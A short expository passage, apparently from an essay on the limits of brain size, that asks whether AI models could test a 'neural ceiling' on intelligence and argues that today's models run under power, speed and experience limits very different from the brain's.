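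AI is slightly more relevant to the neural ceiling, because AI models use networks loosely inspired by the brain. Cannell himself says that larger networks keep getting better at modelling the real world, given enough experience and computing power. That suggests a larger brain might also improve if it had more time to learn. But real neurons are slow, need food and have to fit inside a skull. A machine would be a good test of the neural ceiling only if it worked under similar limits, with signals no faster than a nerve's, about 10 to 20 watts of power and one lifetime of experience. Today's leading models are far from meeting those conditions.
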